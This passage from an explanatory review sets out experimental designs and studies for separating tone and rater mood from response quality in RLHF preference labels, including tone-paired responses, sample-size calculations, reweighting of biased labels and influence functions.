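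### The same content in two tones

A cleaner method keeps the content fixed and varies only how it sounds. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with formatting. They removed a feature, such as bold text or emojis, from responses and tested which version reward models and AI judges preferred. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emojis 87% of the time.

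Changing a paragraph's tone, unlike deleting an emoji, may alter its claims, so someone has to check the result. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) describes a study of whether emotional framing makes people worse at spotting fallacies. An AI rewrote arguments to sound more emotional, two graduate students judged whether the rewritten arguments preserved the original reasoning, and crowdworkers separately rated their emotional appeal. The same division of labour would suit annotating AI responses.

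To separate tone from quality, an experiment needs to vary both. For the baking request, a writer could produce the correct answer (multiply by 2.25) and the wrong one (multiply by 1.5), each in a warm and a flat version of about the same length. Before the session, each rater uses two sliders to report how pleasant their mood is and how energised they feel, as in the replication by Efendic and colleagues. Software then assigns raters at random to pairs drawn from many such topics, randomises which response appears on the left, and shows each rater a topic only once.

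The pairs have different uses:

- **Tone.** Warm and correct against flat and correct, or warm and wrong against flat and wrong. The content is the same, so any consistent preference comes from the tone.
- **Quality.** Warm and correct against warm and wrong, or flat and correct against flat and wrong. The tone is the same, so any consistent preference comes from the content.
- **Conflict.** Flat and correct against warm and wrong. This resembles the hard cases in real data, but a single result mixes tone with quality.

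To test the effect of mood, the researcher compares how often raters in different moods choose the warm version in the tone pairs. The quality pairs are just as necessary. The table below uses invented numbers, in which correctness adds 1.5 and warmth adds 0.5 to a response's score for a rater in a neutral mood.

| State of the rater | Warm beats flat, same content | Correct beats wrong, same tone | Flat and correct beats warm and wrong |
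|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62% | 82% | 73% |
| Warmth adds 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 71% | 82% | 65% |
| Correctness adds 1.1 instead of 1.5 | 62% | 75% | 65% |
| Both count half as much | 56% | 68% | 62% |

A rater who strongly prefers warmth and a rater who has stopped checking the arithmetic give the same result in the conflict pair. A developer who had only that pair would see the correct answer's share fall from 73% to 65% but couldn't tell which problem to fix. The other two columns show which it is. Because the researcher controls the content, they also don't need the kind of regression adjustment that made the Chatbot Arena votes so hard to interpret.

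Researchers could also ask some raters which version in each tone pair is more accurate, with a tie as an option. Both versions make the same claims, so if raters tended to pick the warm one, that would mean tone had affected perceived accuracy.

In this experiment, a rater may choose the warm version because they think a user deserves courtesy, without enjoying it themselves. Asking some raters afterwards how each version made them feel would help, though they may not know what influenced their choice. The experiment also measures mood without assigning it, so a link between mood and choice could come from other differences between cheerful and gloomy raters. Only assigning moods at random would rule that out.

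### How many labels the mood test needs

Suppose raters in one mood choose the warm version 50% of the time and raters in another mood choose it 53% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent labels in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.53, the first term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.499 and the denominator is 0.0009, so n is about 4,350. Halving the difference would quadruple n.

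The required number of labels is higher because labels from the same rater are not independent. If each rater judges 20 tone pairs and one rater's choices correlate with each other at 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and each group needs about 8,500 labels, or about 425 raters. Uneven groups also raise the total. With the 74% to 23% split between pleasant and unpleasant moods among Qiu and colleagues' workers, the experiment would need about 12,400 independent labels, compared with 8,700 for equal groups.

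Testing tone itself takes far fewer labels, because the researcher compares one percentage with a known 50%. About 2,200 independent labels would be enough to detect a warm share of 53%, and about 135 would be enough to detect 62%. A project as large as HelpSteer3-Preference, which has at least three labels for each of more than 40,000 comparisons, could run the mood test with a modest part of its budget.

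The labels from the tone pairs should be kept out of the training data, or at least added with care. When two responses differ only in tone, a reward model can learn only a tone preference from the choice. Zhang and colleagues showed how little data it takes to create such a preference for formatting. They started with preference data that contained no lists and added pairs in which the preferred response differed by having one. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

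### Rating again, or rating later

Asking raters to judge the same pair twice separates passing influences from lasting ones, and is most useful when repeated after both a short and a long gap. If 10% of choices change within an hour and 18% change after two weeks, the additional 8 percentage points reflect influences that vary over weeks but not over an hour, such as mood, practice, new knowledge and forgetting. Raters may also repeat a choice within the hour because they remember it, so the 8 points may overstate the real change.

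Repeating a rating won't by itself expose felt appeal that lasts, because the rater may find the same response appealing again. A delay can help, since the first reaction may fade or the consequences may become clear. Kirk and colleagues saw most of the extra appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots fade within a month. A rater who has eaten the cake has better evidence about the baking advice than one who has only read the advice. But raters can only get that evidence by using the response, which rules out most paid raters. Two rounds also cost at least twice as much as one, and people drop out, as nearly half did in the two-week experiment by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues.

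### Checking facts before choosing

Checking facts first should help raters who misjudge a response's accuracy because they like it, but not raters who know it is wrong and like it anyway.

In the baking case, the rater would work out the multiplier before seeing either response. For longer responses, the developer could extract the claims, restate them in neutral language and have the rater verify them before reading the originals, since a rater who has already read the warm version may check its claims less strictly. Randomly assigning some raters to check first and others to check afterwards would show how much of the preference for the warm answer depended on a mistaken belief. If raters who had just calculated 2.25 still chose the warm, wrong answer, they would be choosing it for a reason other than believing it was correct.

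The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues could not look anything up, and they did worse when the misconception was obscure. Checking facts would presumably have helped them most in those cases. It takes research time, though AI agents can now do some of the work, as they did for Arena's factuality ranking. Checking doesn't help when the user wants comfort and neither reply makes a checkable claim. It may also tilt labels too far towards accuracy by making raters think about facts just before they choose.

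### Raters whom the response does not address

A developer could give the same pair of responses to a user who has just described their own quarrel and to a stranger, then compare their choices. Unlike the stranger, the user has a stake in hearing that they were right. If users choose the validating response more often than strangers do, the difference gives some idea of how much that stake affects their choices.

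The difference between a user's rating and a stranger's rating of the same reply reflects more than the user's bias. A user who writes about a quarrel, for example, knows things about it that they never typed, and is a better judge of whether the reply consoled them. Strangers' feelings can also affect their ratings. In the samples that Rehani and colleagues studied, readers who saw a chatbot as enthusiastic rated its information higher, even though the conversation was not theirs.

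Users could judge whether a reply comforted them while strangers judge whether its claims were sound, so that one person's liking for the reply doesn't affect both judgments. The developer would have to recruit willing users, protect what they disclosed, and decide how much weight to give comfort. Many users would reasonably refuse to let a stranger read conversations about private matters such as illness or divorce.

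### Recording mood and naming its causes

Raters can report their mood on two sliders in a few seconds at the start of a session, and the software can automatically log the time, the breaks and the last few prompts. With this record, a developer could check whether raters who report a low mood choose warm responses more often, or whether choices drift after a run of upsetting prompts.

Asking raters about their mood may change their labels, though. In the 1983 telephone experiment, students' moods stopped affecting their judgments once the interviewer had mentioned the weather. A mood slider might have the same effect, in which case measuring mood would hide its influence. Researchers can test for this by asking a random half of the raters before they start and the other half when they finish. If the two halves choose differently, the question has affected the labels.

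A developer might tell raters that a bad night's sleep or the previous batch of prompts may be affecting how they feel. The theory of misattribution predicts that people will then discount the feeling, but the evidence that this would help much is weak. In the original experiments, which measured life satisfaction, it worked only for people in bad moods, and later replications found that mood had little influence on life satisfaction. The advice could also lead raters to discount a reaction that the response deserved. For example, they might blame lack of sleep for their annoyance at a callous reply.

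Mood reports also intrude on raters, who have good reason to say they feel fine if they think admitting to a low mood will lose them shifts. The reports would be more honest and less intrusive if the employer couldn't link them to names, though researchers would still need a code to connect each person's sessions.

### Instructions, training and beliefs

Developers could tell raters to judge accuracy and ignore charm. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied whether people can follow such a standard, though in a setting far from chatbots. People compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Everyone learned these rules, and the researchers could use them to calculate which route was better by a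 given standard.

The researchers tried to steer people towards one of two standards. One was the total number of points collected along the route. The other, called regret, was how far the route's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A lucky route with poor decisions can do well on the first standard and badly on the second. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the standards or to a control group.

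| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did choices move towards the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both |
| Taught people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Yes, for both |
| Taught them in one game, then had them judge another | 10 | Yes for points, no for regret |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly for points, not significantly for regret |

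The display worked even though nobody told people to use it. This suggests putting verified facts beside two AI responses could shift labels towards accuracy without further instruction. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices only a little, far less than the display did. In a version of the game that involved chance, one question significantly moved people towards a different standard from the one it was meant to encourage.

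Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people. Long rating guides might do the same. Following a standard more closely did not always give a better result. When people had learned to judge by points, the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers could check whether people followed the standard only because they had written the scoring rules. A condolence message has no such rules, so a developer could see that a new instruction had changed the labels but not whether it had improved them.

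Raters' beliefs about the AI can also affect their preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between a faster and a more cautious drive by a simulated self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Each group had 46 people after quality checks, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that a randomly chosen person from the crash group would show a stronger preference for caution than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the group that watched nothing.

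Dandekar and colleagues interpret this as an effect of beliefs about the car's ability, and written comments support that interpretation because participants who had seen the crashes described a less capable driver. But watching a car crash is also unpleasant, and the study did not separate doubt about the car from unease. The same problem could arise in a study of raters' moods. If a researcher lowered raters' mood by showing them a chatbot being cruel, their later choices might reflect what they had learned about chatbots rather than their mood, so a mood induction should have nothing to do with AI.

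### Giving suspect labels less weight

Most existing preference data came from none of these designs, so some researchers try to repair it afterwards. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate how likely each label is to reflect a cognitive bias, then train less on the suspicious ones. They add a factor β to the Bradley-Terry formula (this is not the β that limits a chatbot's drift during training):

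P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β(r(A) − r(B)))

β = sigmoid(k(θ − D))

D is the judge model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The threshold θ sets where the discount begins, and k sets how sharp it is. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. When the two responses have equal scores, the second label shifts those scores about a twentieth as much as the first.

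This can reverse a majority. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct one. Ordinary fitting puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1, but if the judge gives the three labels a D of 0.8 and the fourth a D of 0.2, fitting with those values puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6. Because D depends on the response the rater chose, a rater who resists a tempting error keeps their full influence.

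Horter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke errors such as anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy. They simulated biased raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, a language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.8% after training with fixed weights, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted weights.

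The gain depended on the judge's accuracy, which correlated 0.84 with the improvement across types of bias. The correct-answer rate rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55%. The researchers also needed known answers. On the larger dataset, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types the judge systematically scored backwards and reverse those scores, and they chose k and θ to separate correct labels from biased ones.

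A judge that reads only the prompt, the responses and the choice can't observe emotion. It could detect that a rater had picked the warm answer with the wrong multiplier, but not whether the rater was bored, hurried or charmed. Where there is no correct answer, as with the failed nursing exam, it could only compare the choice with its own preferences. An AI judge that favors emojis as much as GPT-4 Turbo did may be poor at identifying when a cheerful tone has swayed a rater. It might also discount raters who had good reason to choose comfort. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they limit their case to errors that psychologists have documented well.

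### Tracing labels that do harm

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start from the reward model's mistakes and work back to the labels. They assemble a small validation set of comparisons that they trust. For each training label, they then estimate how the model's error on the trusted set would change if that label had slightly more weight:

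influence of label i = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on label i with respect to the model's parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the total loss on the trusted set, and H is the Hessian of the training loss, which describes its curvature. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

Suppose a reward model has one parameter, its weight on warmth. A rater chose the warm, wrong baking answer, so raising the weight lowers the penalty for this label, with a slope of −0.5. In the trusted set, the preferred answers are blunt and correct, so raising the weight increases the penalty there, with a slope of 0.4. If H is 2, the influence is −0.4 × ½ × (−0.5) = 0.1, and the label counts as harmful. If the preferred answers in the trusted set were warm instead, the slope there would be −0.4, the influence would be −0.1, and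 the same label would count as helpful.

To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped some labels to favour longer or more sycophantic responses. They measured the probability that a flipped label scored as more harmful than an unflipped one, where guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough for good results, but the results depended on which comparisons were used. With a trusted set in which the longer response always won, the figure for length bias fell to 0.20, meaning that unflipped labels usually scored as more harmful than flipped ones. Another trusted set, in which concise responses won, came from HelpSteer2, whose prompts and responses look quite different from those in HH-RLHF. It gave 0.62.

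A score of 0.71 is too low for automatic deletion. In the sycophancy test, about 4% of labels were flipped. On a typical curve with that score, a threshold that caught 60% of the flipped labels would also catch 30% of the rest. The developer would delete nearly a third of the data, and only about 8% of the deleted labels would be flipped. The method is better for choosing which labels a person should recheck.

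Min and colleagues tried this on the unaltered labels. Four people, two of them authors, re-judged the 100 labels that seemed most harmful in the sycophancy analysis and 100 random ones, without seeing the original choices. They disagreed with 55 of the first group and 33 of the second. In the length analysis, they disagreed with 47 and 13. The method does find questionable labels in real human data, but the new judgments are also preferences and could reflect the judges' own biases.

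To look for emotion with Min and colleagues' method, a developer would need a trusted set of response pairs in which experts had judged the less appealing response to be better. The conflict pairs from the two-by-two experiment would work. The method would then identify labels that train the model to favor warmth over accuracy, regardless of why raters chose them. The developer would still need a separate record of mood to tell whether those labels came disproportionately from raters in a particular state.

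Newer methods also need someone to specify the target. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights individual training pairs according to how the finished model's properties respond to them, but a developer must first define the property to change. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) adjust the reward model rather than the labels. They found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five high-quality reward models, and that their correction worked for simple biases but not for every kind. Filtering the data can also leave a bias in place. When Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing bold text from a training set, the resulting reward model still preferred bold 57.5% of the time.

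### Brain and facial signals

Brain and facial signals might avoid the problem of asking people how they feel, but researchers have used them as feedback mainly with robots and games. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses an electrical response that the brain produces when a person sees a mistake. The researchers replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot, and used the decoded signals to help train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 54% with a carefully designed reward and 0% with a reward only for finishing the task.

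The response indicates that something looked wrong, which is closer to perceived quality than to felt appeal. It also follows a visible event at a known moment, whereas a reader may take a minute to sense that something is wrong with a paragraph. A camera that caught a rater smiling at response B would add evidence of evoked feeling, but the rater might still choose A, and few raters would welcome either device.

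### The designs compared

| Design | What it separates | What it assumes | Cost | Closest evidence from AI responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | Reported appeal from judged quality | Liking does not leak into the quality answer | A few more questions per pair | Crowdworkers' dislike of decoys spread to their marks for factual accuracy |
| Same content in two tones | The effect of tone from the effect of content | Rewriting leaves the claims unchanged | Writing and checking extra versions, and thousands of labels to detect a small mood effect | Paired versions revealed format biases in reward models and AI judges |
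| Repeated or delayed rating | Passing influences from lasting ones | Raters do not just remember their first choice | At least twice the labels, plus dropouts | PRISM participants sometimes gave identical answers very different scores |
| Facts before choice | Believing a wrong answer from liking it anyway | Someone can check the claims | Research time or AI fact-checking | Crowdworkers who could not look things up did worse on obscure misconceptions |
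| Raters not addressed | The user's stake from a stranger's judgment | Strangers understand what the user needs | Recruiting both groups, and lost context and privacy | Outsiders who saw a chatbot as flattering rated its information lower |
| Mood and session record | Choices that vary with mood from those that do not | Raters report honestly, and asking does not alter the choice | A few seconds per session, and some privacy | Public preference datasets rarely record mood, so most evidence comes from other crowd work |
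| Instructions and training | A stated standard from the rater's own | Raters can apply the standard without tiring | Training time | The experiments described here used grid games and driving videos |
| Reweighting by an AI judge | Choices that look biased from the rest | The judge recognises the bias | One judgment per label, plus known examples | Simulated labels on multiple-choice answers |
| Influence functions | Labels that conflict with a trusted set from the rest | The trusted set is right and resembles the data | At least 50 trusted pairs, and about 11 hours of computing per 100,000 labels | People disagreed with 55 of 100 suspect labels and 33 of 100 random ones |
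| Brain signals | An automatic reaction from a deliberate choice | The reaction follows a clear event | Equipment, calibration and privacy | The recordings described here came from people watching a robot |
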